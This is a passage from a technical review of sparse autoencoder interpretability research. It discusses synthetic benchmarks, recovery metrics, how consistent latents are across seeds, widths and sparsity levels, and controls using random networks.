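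For comparison, the researchers trained supervised linear classifiers to detect the 4,096 most common features, and the classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.974. They had the advantage of learning from the correct labels, but their success shows that a linear readout can detect these features accurately. The SAEs' lower scores are therefore not due to the features being impossible to read.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same data to audit other metrics and found MCCs between 0.56 and 0.79 across 35 trained SAEs. As L0 rose, MCC stayed level or rose slightly, while F1 fell steadily in four of the five architectures. Unlike MCC, F1 penalizes a latent for firing when its feature is absent. The best L0 therefore depends on whether a researcher wants accurate directions or accurate firing.

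SAEs that use matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1 scores. *SynthSAEBench* then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which made the features overlap more. As overlap increased, the other SAEs explained less variance, while the matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the known features less well.

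The calculation with random directions suggests why. Picking 25 of 4,096 unrelated directions by the same procedure would explain roughly 30% of the variance in 768 dimensions and 70% in 256. A more powerful encoder can make a wrong dictionary look good, which complicates the advice, implied by *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, to improve encoders.

*SynthSAEBench* attributes the imperfect recovery to SAE designs and training, since the features really are linear directions. However, an SAE with 4,096 latents cannot represent 16,384 features separately, and mixing some of them can reduce its squared error. The paper acknowledges this and treats mixing as a problem for better designs to solve, but the benchmark doesn't separate errors caused by a narrow dictionary from errors that would remain in a wide one.

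The ranking of architectures is also less secure than the small differences between seeds suggest. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ran its own four architectures on the same benchmark and measured the average nearest cosine:

| Architecture | Score at k = 20 | Score at k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

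The Matryoshka SAE came last here but first in *SynthSAEBench*, which didn't test TopK. The two papers used different scores and training settings. *SynthSAEBench* also added a loss term for each nested subset of the Matryoshka SAE, which reduced the number of latents that almost never fire. Until someone runs all the architectures with the same score and equally careful tuning, neither ranking is a good reason to choose one architecture over another.

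### Allowing too few or too many active latents

The experiments so far mostly give the SAE roughly the right number of active features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested the effect of getting that number wrong. They built data from 40 features with exactly 8 active per input, then trained TopK SAEs with 40 latents and k from 2 to 16, five times for each value. Recovery, measured by MCC, peaked at k = 8. It fell sharply when k was too small and more gradually when k was too large.

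Song and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to capacity. An SAE with too few active latents has to merge features or leave some out, while one with too many can still represent every feature but may learn near-duplicates. This agrees with *Sparse but Wrong* and suggests that a researcher who is unsure of the right number should err on the high side.

The peak at k = 8 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the activations had only 8 dimensions. Any 8 linearly independent directions can reproduce any point in 8 dimensions exactly, so 8 is the smallest k that allows perfect reconstruction with almost any dictionary. It was also the true number of active features, so the experiment doesn't show which of these produced the peak. The uniqueness theorems don't apply, because they require every 16 directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible in 8 dimensions. Repeating the sweep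 with 8 active features in, say, 50 dimensions would separate the two explanations.

On *SynthSAEBench*, however, Chanin's MCC scores had no clear peak near the true L0 of 34, and in the rerun by *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* all four architectures scored higher at k = 100 than at k = 20. The benchmark's data have many more features than the recommended SAE has latents, so a peak at the true L0 may require a dictionary of the right width.

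Song and colleagues also varied the ratio of latents to features. With 160 latents for 80 features, MCC was 0.95, but this score does not account for the 80 surplus latents. With 80 latents for 800 features, MCC was about 0.74. When they divided the 800 features into ten groups of unequal frequency, the number of latents matched to a group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34, so a group twice as common as another got about 2.5 times as many.

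### How hard the tests are

A recovery score is hard to interpret without knowing what a random dictionary would get. In a small space, every direction has a close neighbor by accident. The chance scores in this table are estimates for random latents that have never seen the data:

| Test | Dimensions | Features and latents | MCC by chance | MCC after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues, equal width | 8 | 16 and 16 | about 0.6 | 0.63 (ReLU), 0.97 (TopK) |
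| Song and colleagues, narrow SAE | 20 | 800 and 80 | about 0.7 | 0.74 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 768 | 16,384 and 4,096 | about 0.15 | 0.56–0.79 |

The ReLU SAE's score of 0.63 and the narrow SAE's 0.74 are both close to chance, so they are weak evidence of even partial recovery. A score of 0.74 on *SynthSAEBench* would be much stronger evidence. The threshold of 0.8 in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem, because in 100 dimensions a random latent almost never scores that high against a feature.

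However, 100 dimensions make the task harder in another way. Suppose 20 features with strength 1 are active, and an encoder reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. The reading for an absent feature comes entirely from interference by the active features, and has a standard deviation of √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would have readings above 1, the average reading for an active feature.

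If the encoder kept the 20 highest readings, only about a third would belong to active features. No other linear encoder could do much better on the equal-frequency data. The TopK SAE that found 99.9% of the directions must therefore have activated many wrong latents, an error the cosine score doesn't measure.

Interference is much weaker in *SynthSAEBench*. With 34 features of equal strength active in 768 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.21. Only about one input in 60 would have any absent feature with a reading as high as an average active feature's.

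The typical similarity between a feature and its closest neighbor is also higher in the first dataset, at about 0.36, than in the second, at about 0.15. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a billion random features would produce a similarity of 0.15 in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. In 6,000 dimensions, even ten trillion would produce less than 0.1. The 100-dimensional test is therefore probably harsher on this measure than any current language model, if the model's features are spread out like random directions.

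### From simulated data to a real network

*SynthSAEBench* presents itself as a lower bound, arguing that an SAE that fails when the features are linear by construction is very unlikely to work on a real model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also argues that more realistic data would only be harder. Both arguments assume that the synthetic data are easier in every way that matters. The data are easier in that their features are exactly linear and, in the second paper, independent. But the interference in 100 dimensions may make them harder than real activations, so failure on them doesn't imply failure on a language model.

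The failures show that two methods with similar designs can produce completely different dictionaries from the same data, even with the correct settings. A researcher could not have learned this from explained variance alone.

We learn less about real networks from success, because the researcher has built the data to suit the method. The generator adds up a few fixed directions, which is also how an SAE's decoder works. If a network represents some concepts as curves or spreads them over several dimensions, a perfect score on such data gives no reason to expect that an SAE will recover them. *SynthSAEBench* adds that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate.

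Varying the assumptions behind the synthetic data is a partial remedy. *SynthSAEBench* varied the strength of the correlations, the feature frequencies, the depth of the feature hierarchies and the spread of feature strengths. Matryoshka SAEs usually still had the best feature recovery, and matching pursuit SAEs usually still had the best reconstruction. But when feature strengths varied widely, the old ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty had the best MCC, and the researchers don't know why. If real features vary that much in strength, the benchmark's usual ranking could be misleading.

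The researchers' main reason for thinking their results carry over to language models is that the benchmark reproduces several patterns already seen there. For example, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but perform well, matching pursuit does the reverse, and supervised classifiers outperform SAEs. This makes the benchmark more credible, but the researchers knew these patterns when they designed it, and data built on different assumptions might reproduce them too. The evidence would be stronger if the benchmark correctly predicted how a new architecture would perform on a language model before anyone had tried it.

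## What changes when the seed, dictionary width, sparsity level or data change

The true features of a real network are unknown, but researchers can train an SAE twice with one setting changed and compare the two dictionaries. If the dictionaries differ, at most one can be the network's own set of features. If they agree, the activations may determine the result, or both runs may just share a bias, such as an L0 that is too low.

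### Two runs that differ only in the seed

The seed fixes an SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, as the MCC does, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction (the weights used to compute a latent from the activation). They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

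Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. About 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would have gone unmatched in all eight. So training finds some latents repeatedly and others perhaps only once.

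Latents in the second group can still be described. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses some describable latents that another run would find.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64 on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. Roughly half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while 8–10% were unstable, reappearing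 in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable group at first, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

### What counts as the same latent

The figures for GPT-2 and Llama come from different tests, so they don't show that GPT-2's features are far more reproducible than Llama's. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) gives a third figure, only 20%, for SAEs on Pythia-70M.

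| Study | Network and site | Latents | Required for a match | Latents matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,072 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | The same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Nearest decoder direction at least 0.7 | 75% |
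| Li | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 16,384 | Nearest decoder direction above 0.9 | 20% |

Li also found that agreement between SAEs rose with training, reaching 20% after 200 million activations, far less training than the 8 billion tokens that Paulo and Belrose used. Li's runs also used different data orders, whereas the two other studies kept the order fixed. When Li gave two runs the same starting weights and changed only the data order, just 30% of their latents still matched after training, so the starting weights are not the only source of chance variation.

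Song and colleagues take the more optimistic view that TopK SAEs can reach a consistency of about 0.80 on language models. This is an MCC between two learned dictionaries, however, so it is an average similarity and does not mean that 80% of the latents match. Three imaginary pairs of dictionaries, all with an average of 0.80, show how little one number says about the other:

| Similarities after pairing | Matched at 0.7 | Matched at 0.9 |
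| --- | --- | --- |
| All latents at 0.80 | 100% | 0% |
| Half at 0.98, half at 0.62 | 50% | 50% |
| Four fifths at 0.95, one fifth at 0.20 | 80% | 80% |

A threshold of 0.7 rules out chance matches in 768 dimensions, but it still lets latents match when their directions are 46 degrees apart. In the earlier example of colored shapes, the combined direction for "blue square" has a similarity of 0.707 with the direction for "blue", so a latent for blue squares would narrowly match a latent for everything blue. A threshold of 0.9 allows only 26 degrees and would reject that match.

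Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, found that pairing latents one-to-one gives nearly the same answer as taking the nearest latent. The choice of network doesn't fully explain why results differ. On the residual stream of a version of Pythia-160M, also with 32,768 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs. This implies that two runs share at least 54% of their latents on average, compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on an MLP layer. Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule about encoders, the different layer type and the amount of training could each account for the gap.

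Studies seem to genuinely disagree about whether TopK SAEs are more consistent than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were much more consistent in synthetic tests. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite on language models, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The language model results deserve more weight because the ReLU SAE scored close to chance in the synthetic test.

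### Different axes in the same region

An unstable latent might be noise, or it might be one of several ways to describe something the network represents. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for both views. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. A typical unstable latent responded to words containing "cran", and a typical stable one to the phrase "no longer". Removing stable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

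However, the researchers found that the subspace best fitting the directions of the unstable latents in one SAE fitted those in another almost as well. They propose that different runs learn the same region of activation space but with different axes, as happens with the rotated axes of Gaussian data.

A test of whether this could happen used synthetic data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds almost always learned the same features for the 80. The features learned for the other 20 reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself matched across runs far better than chance.

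The plane in the synthetic data has far fewer dimensions than any subspace the researchers found in GPT-2. By their measure, the unstable directions in GPT-2 spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones. Knowing that a latent lies in a space that large tells you rather little about it. The researchers got better evidence by training a classifier to recognize unstable latents from their directions in one SAE. It worked about as well on another SAE, with an F1 score of around 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for calling every latent unstable.

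Li tested a related idea, that one run's latents might be combinations of another's. For each decoder direction in one SAE, Li looked for a sum of up to 32 directions from another SAE, with positive weights, that came as close as a similarity of 0.9:

| Directions needed from the other SAE | Share of latents |
| --- | --- |
| One | 20% |
| Two to four | 15% |
| Five to 32 | 36% |
| More than 32, or no good fit | 29% |

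When Li rotated the other SAE's dictionary at random, which keeps all its internal angles, the same search failed for practically every latent. Having 32 directions to choose in a 512-dimensional space therefore doesn't by itself explain the original success, and the two dictionaries have much more in common than the 20% of exact matches suggests. The encoder directions agreed less, and at the next layer 76% of them had no good fit. Two SAEs can cover nearly the same region of the space but differ in which latents fire.

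Researchers can combine several runs to get a more reproducible dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but some of its latents became less reproducible during this training. Minimizing reconstruction error apparently moves some latents toward directions that other runs would not learn.

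### Splitting in wider dictionaries

Changing the dictionary width changes what the latents mean. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in one dictionary. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it raises the question of which dictionary has the real feature.

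Leask and colleagues devised a method called stitching to find out what a larger dictionary adds. A researcher adds latents from one SAE to another, or exchanges them, and sees whether the error falls. The method turns a small SAE into a larger one in three steps:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one. Call the latent "novel" if this falls below a threshold, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise.
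2. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time.
3. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE that exceeds the threshold, then exchange each linked group as a whole.

One experiment moved latents from larger GPT-2 SAEs into smaller ones, doubling the width four times from 768 to 12,288. On average, adding novel latents reduced the error and raised L0. Exchanging groups of latents also reduced the error but lowered L0, because the larger SAE used fewer active latents to represent similar information.

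Of the 1,536 latents in the second SAE, 657 were novel. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the 768-latent SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

Incompleteness alone is weak evidence against canonical features. A dictionary of 768 latents would be too small for any plausible number of features, and Peng's recovery principle also predicts that wider dictionaries will add features. The count of novel latents depends on the similarity threshold. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, so a latent with a similarity of 0.5 would be novel in GPT-2 but not in Gemma. They had a good reason for these thresholds, since latents below 0.7 in GPT-2 tended to improve the smaller SAE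 when added, but the counts aren't comparable across models.

More troublingly, some latents from the larger SAE in the linked groups each resembled several latents from the smaller SAE, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". Splitting alone would have each latent in the larger SAE descend from one in the smaller SAE, so this suggested that larger dictionaries were also combining features.

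### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, treating each direction as a data point. The meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct these directions from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active for each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for "rugby" broke down into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. The one for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

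The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. If those directions were spread evenly through the space, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 6%, so the decomposition has found real structure. But the unexplained 45% may include whatever distinguishes "Einstein" from another famous German scientist.

The researchers also gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was easier than it sounds because a language model had written each meta-latent's description from the latents on which it was active, which could have included the correct answer.

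The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from an ordinary small SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. Many latents in the large dictionary are therefore approximately sums of latents in a small one.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical dictionary and that researchers should try several for each task. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) found that the best width can also depend on the model. They suppressed latents to make models forget a fictional author, then divided the increase in loss on that author by the increase on other authors. Going from about 4,000 to 64,000 latents raised this ratio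 from 1.1 to 5.5 in GPT-2 Large and from 3.1 to 6.1 in Llama 3.2 1B. In GPT-2 Small, the ratio fell slightly, from 2.3 to 2.0.

Width may not be the only cause, because the researchers suppressed the same numbers of latents in every dictionary. The maximum, 500, was 12% of the smallest dictionary but less than 1% of the largest, so the intervention may have been weaker in wide dictionaries.

### Latents that persist and parents that return

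Peng and colleagues predicted from their recovery principle that the most common features should appear in a small dictionary and stay in every larger one. If large dictionaries instead mostly split and recombined the latents of small ones, few latents would remain as width increased. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

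At a width of 4,096, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries. The threshold was again 0.7, so some of these matches could be mixtures like "blue square". The researchers also compared when latents fire, requiring a correlation of 0.7 between their activations, and 60% and 66% persisted. This second test is more convincing because a "blue square" latent would not match "blue". Their correlation is only 0.5 if all nine combinations of color and shape are equally common and latents are either on or off.

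More common latents were more likely to persist, as the principle predicts. The larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, plus a growing number of rare ones. K-means clusters, by contrast, only became smaller as their number grew.

The theory also predicts that a general latent lost through splitting should come back in a wide enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues found examples of this among latents for first letters. The table shows how often the latent for "begins with a" fired on texts with four particular beginnings:

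| Dictionary width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general "a" latent on most of those texts, and each of their directions contained a good part of the general "a" direction. At 131,072, the dictionary had both a general latent and specific ones. Peng and colleagues compare this to molecules in the smaller dictionaries separating into atoms in the largest. On three sets of labeled hierarchies (letters, places and species), the best latents matched the labels most accurately at the two largest widths, for both general and specific categories.

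But k also increased with width. The researchers used k = 32 for dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, k = 64 for those up to 32,768, and k = 128 for the two largest. When they gave the smaller SAEs the larger k as well, the general latent no longer disappeared. They acknowledge that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. The persistence result does not depend on the change in k, since they reproduced it with k fixed at 128.

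These findings seem to contradict those of Leask and colleagues, but the two groups made opposite assumptions about which dictionary to trust. Leask's group wrote the latents of a large dictionary as sums drawn from a set of roughly 2,000 simpler ones and concluded that the large dictionary contains compounds. Peng's group took the 131,072-latent dictionary as its stand-in for the true features, wrote the latents of smaller dictionaries as sums of its latents, and concluded that the small dictionaries contain compounds. For example, one latent in the 4,096-wide dictionary mixed mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. Both decompositions can be correct as linear algebra, but neither shows by itself which directions are basic.

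### How a wrong L0 mixes features

The sparsity level may determine whether latents match individual features, because an SAE with too low an L0 can reduce its error by mixing features in one latent. Suppose every input contains feature A, half of the inputs also contain feature B, and both have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. If the SAE can use only one latent per input, a latent pointing exactly along A has a squared error of 0 when A is alone and 1 when B is present, which averages 0.5. Tilting the latent 32 degrees toward B lowers the average to 0.19. The tilted latent still has a similarity of 0.85 with A, so it would count as a match for A at a threshold of 0.7.

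*Sparse but Wrong* shows that setting a trained SAE's L0 too low can make its latents mix correlated features. Its simplest dataset has five perpendicular features, with two active on average, and one of the five tends to appear with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the co-occurring feature. When that feature was instead negatively correlated with the others, their latents mixed in a negative component of it.

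This second case is worrying because negative correlations are very common in language. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature because the two rarely occur together.

With 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the effect was larger. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent started anywhere nearby moves away from it.

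Setting L0 too high also mixed features but left many latents correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually came down to 11 still learned the right features, while one that started at 2 and rose to 11 never fully recovered. This is another reason to err on the high side when choosing L0.

### Choosing a sparsity level

Explained variance does not reveal the right L0, since it rises as more latents become active. Agreement between seeds might seem a better guide, but it points the wrong way. These are the results of Gerasimov and colleagues for SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same layer of GPT-2:

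| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 48 | 88% | 56% | 8% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

Among the TopK SAEs, each increase in L0 raises explained variance by one or two points, with no sharp bend to suggest where to stop. Agreement between seeds falls with each increase, as Paulo and Belrose also found. Choosing L0 by reproducibility would therefore mean picking the lowest value tested, which is the mistake *Sparse but Wrong* warns about.

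Runs with different seeds can learn the same wrong latents, because the mixtures that a low L0 produces depend on correlations in the data, which are the same for every seed. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that the latents are correct when every run uses the same L0.

*Sparse but Wrong* proposes a different guide. Latents that have all absorbed pieces of the same features should point in more similar directions, so the paper averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

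c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

The researcher trains SAEs at several values of L0 and looks for the value that gives the smallest c. On the 50-feature data, c was smallest at an L0 of 11, the true value. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen by the paper's method matched the L0 at which small numbers of latents best predicted labeled concepts. The paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

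The synthetic result was almost guaranteed, because the 50 true directions are perpendicular and so have a c of exactly zero. Features in superposition can't all be perpendicular, and related ones may have similar directions for good reasons. If "dog" and "cat" do overlap, the dictionary with the smallest c could be one that has pushed them apart. The agreement with prediction tasks on Gemma is better evidence, though it comes from a single model.

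In the SAEs of Peng and colleagues, the median similarity between the directions of 22 latents for letter combinations beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. The sparsity setting k also doubled, from 64 to 128, so either change could be responsible for the drop.

### Training on different text

An SAE could also learn features of its training text instead of features of the network. Peng and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. One pair of collections divided the datasets into those built from Wikipedia and those not, and another pair divided them at random. When compared by direction, at the usual threshold of 0.7, between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in an SAE trained on different text. Comparing activations gave 22–61%.

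For comparison, the researchers computed the principal components of each collection. At most 15% of these matched across collections, with a median of 1%. They take this as evidence that the SAEs are not merely reflecting similarities between the texts.

However, principal components are an easy baseline to beat. When several directions carry nearly the same variance, a small change in the data can rotate the components freely among them. Two collections could therefore have almost identical principal subspaces but share hardly any individual components. Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that unstable SAE latents have the same weakness. The comparison shows that SAE latents are much less sensitive to the choice of text than principal components are, but the same would probably be true of most methods.

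A more demanding test compares the 59% match across different texts with the match between two dictionaries trained on the same text with different seeds. If the two seeds agree on 60% of latents, the text hardly matters, but if they agree on 95%, it matters a great deal. In the studies that used a threshold of 0.7, on other models and widths, agreement between seeds ranges from 30% to 75%, so either reading is possible for any given pair.

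Latents that fired often in both collections were again more likely to match, as we would expect if each SAE learns the features that are common in its own text. This suggests that a researcher who needs a feature that is rare in ordinary text, such as one for a particular kind of fraud, should not expect to find it in a general-purpose SAE.

### Which results really conflict

The headline figures conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different parts of a dictionary. Peng and colleagues found about 3,000 persistent latents at a width of 4,096, which is only 2.3% of the size of their largest dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries of 131,072 latents shared 30%, or about 39,000. A network could easily have a few thousand common features that every run finds and many rarer ones that each run divides up differently. Firing rates mostly support this picture,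 but Paulo and Belrose also found many unshared latents that fired more often than shared ones, so frequency can't fully explain which latents are shared.

The networks also differ. An embedding model's vector is used for search and comparison, while a language model's residual stream carries the information that later layers use at each token. Peng and colleagues call the residual stream the natural next test. Until someone runs that test, we can't assume that latents in language models persist in the same way.

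The cause of compound latents like "Einstein" is still disputed: either L0 was too low, or any sparse dictionary will combine features once it is wide enough. The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues had an L0 of 35 to 44 at every width from 768 to 98,304, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. Leask's dictionary has 49,152 latents, 64 times the number of dimensions, compared with 32 and 43 times for Peng's largest dictionaries, so it doesn't look too narrow by comparison.

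The same kind of experiment could settle whether low L0 is the cause. It would train GPT-2 SAEs with 49,152 latents at several values of L0, from 40 to perhaps 200, and then train a meta-SAE on each. If low L0 is the cause, the meta-SAE should explain less of the decoder directions as L0 rises, and general latents such as "scientist" should fire on Einstein again. If the meta-SAE decomposes the "Einstein" latent just as easily at every L0, then allowing more active latents will not produce the atomic features that Peng's theory predicts.

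## Comparison with random networks, random directions and other controls

A high score for an SAE means little until we know what a deliberately meaningless method would score. A control provides that baseline by removing one ingredient and keeping the rest, so it tests only the claim that depends on that ingredient. Randomizing the network's weights removes everything it learned. Using a frozen random dictionary removes the learning of directions, rotating a layer removes its preferred axes, and shuffling activations among inputs removes the link between a latent and the text.

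If a control scores as well as the real method, either the method found nothing more than the control did, or the score does not measure what else it found.

### Rotating an image network

Vision researchers used such controls before anyone applied SAEs to language models. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that random combinations of units in an image network were as meaningful as single units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this with labeled images. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network that they had trained to recognize places. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then compared those regions with about 1,200 labeled concepts, such as colors, textures and objects:

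IoU = (area shared by the regions and the concept) / (area covered by either)

A unit counted as a detector if its best IoU was above 0.04. Random regions of the same size would score below about 0.005 for any concept, so 0.04 is well above chance, but it is a lenient threshold for calling a unit a "lamp detector".

Bau and colleagues then rotated the layer's axes at random. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotated layer still contained the same information, because the next layer could undo the rotation. A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

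This is good evidence that the axes of these layers are special, but weaker evidence that other directions are meaningless, because a direction gets no credit for matching a theme that isn't on the list of concepts.

Rotating the activations can't test an SAE in the same way, because rotating the dictionary along with them gives the same latents on every input. A useful test is to rotate only the dictionary, as Li did when checking whether one SAE's directions were sums of another's.

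### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, with k = 32, and trained on 100 million tokens. The researchers did the same for four altered versions of each model:

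| Version | Random part | What it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial weights | All weights, as they were before training | The architecture |
| Re-randomized | All weights | The architecture, and the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and back | The same, plus the learned token vectors |
| Noise inputs | A new random vector each time a token appears | All the other trained weights |

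A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the latent fired on marked tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network overlapped with those for all three networks with random weights. Only the version with noise inputs stayed near chance. Using noise inputs is much like shuffling, because a token no longer has a consistent vector. The near-chance scores in this version show that the scoring procedure doesn't automatically produce high scores.

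The scores do distinguish trained networks from random ones in some settings. Random networks scored noticeably lower in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores also separated the two in one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because individual words are both rare and meaningful, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

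The overlap persisted across several dictionary widths and with ten times as much training data, but the evidence for exact equality is limited. The researchers repeated the main measurements with several seeds only for the 70-million-parameter model. If the scores of individual latents had a standard deviation of 0.15, two averages over 100 latents could differ by 0.04 by chance.

Another of their experiments shows that the description score depends little on the quality of the dictionary. They trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only twice as many latents as dimensions and k = 4. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse, but their latents got similar description scores. The score is computed for one latent at a time, so a dictionary can score well even if it misses most of what is in the activations.

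### Why random networks give describable latents

A network with random weights still gives each token the same vector whenever it appears, and the residual stream carries that vector forward. An SAE can therefore learn latents that detect single tokens. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent responded to "papers" and another to "trainers". A description such as "the word 'papers'" is accurate even though the network has learned nothing.

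A short calculation shows how sparse structure survives a random layer. If the input is a sum of sparse features, x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z the strengths, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The strengths are the same, and only the directions have changed. Random layers may also create apparent sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network, SAEs reconstructed the output almost as well, at a given sparsity, as the output from truly sparse inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia. Either way, activations can score better than a Gaussian control even if they contain nothing the network learned.

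*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such results to a brain scan of a dead salmon. Researchers showed the fish pictures of people in social situations and, using the standard analyses of the time, reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper argues that researchers should test an explanation against explicit alternatives. If a latent supposedly represents an abstract concept, an obvious alternative is that it detects one particular token.

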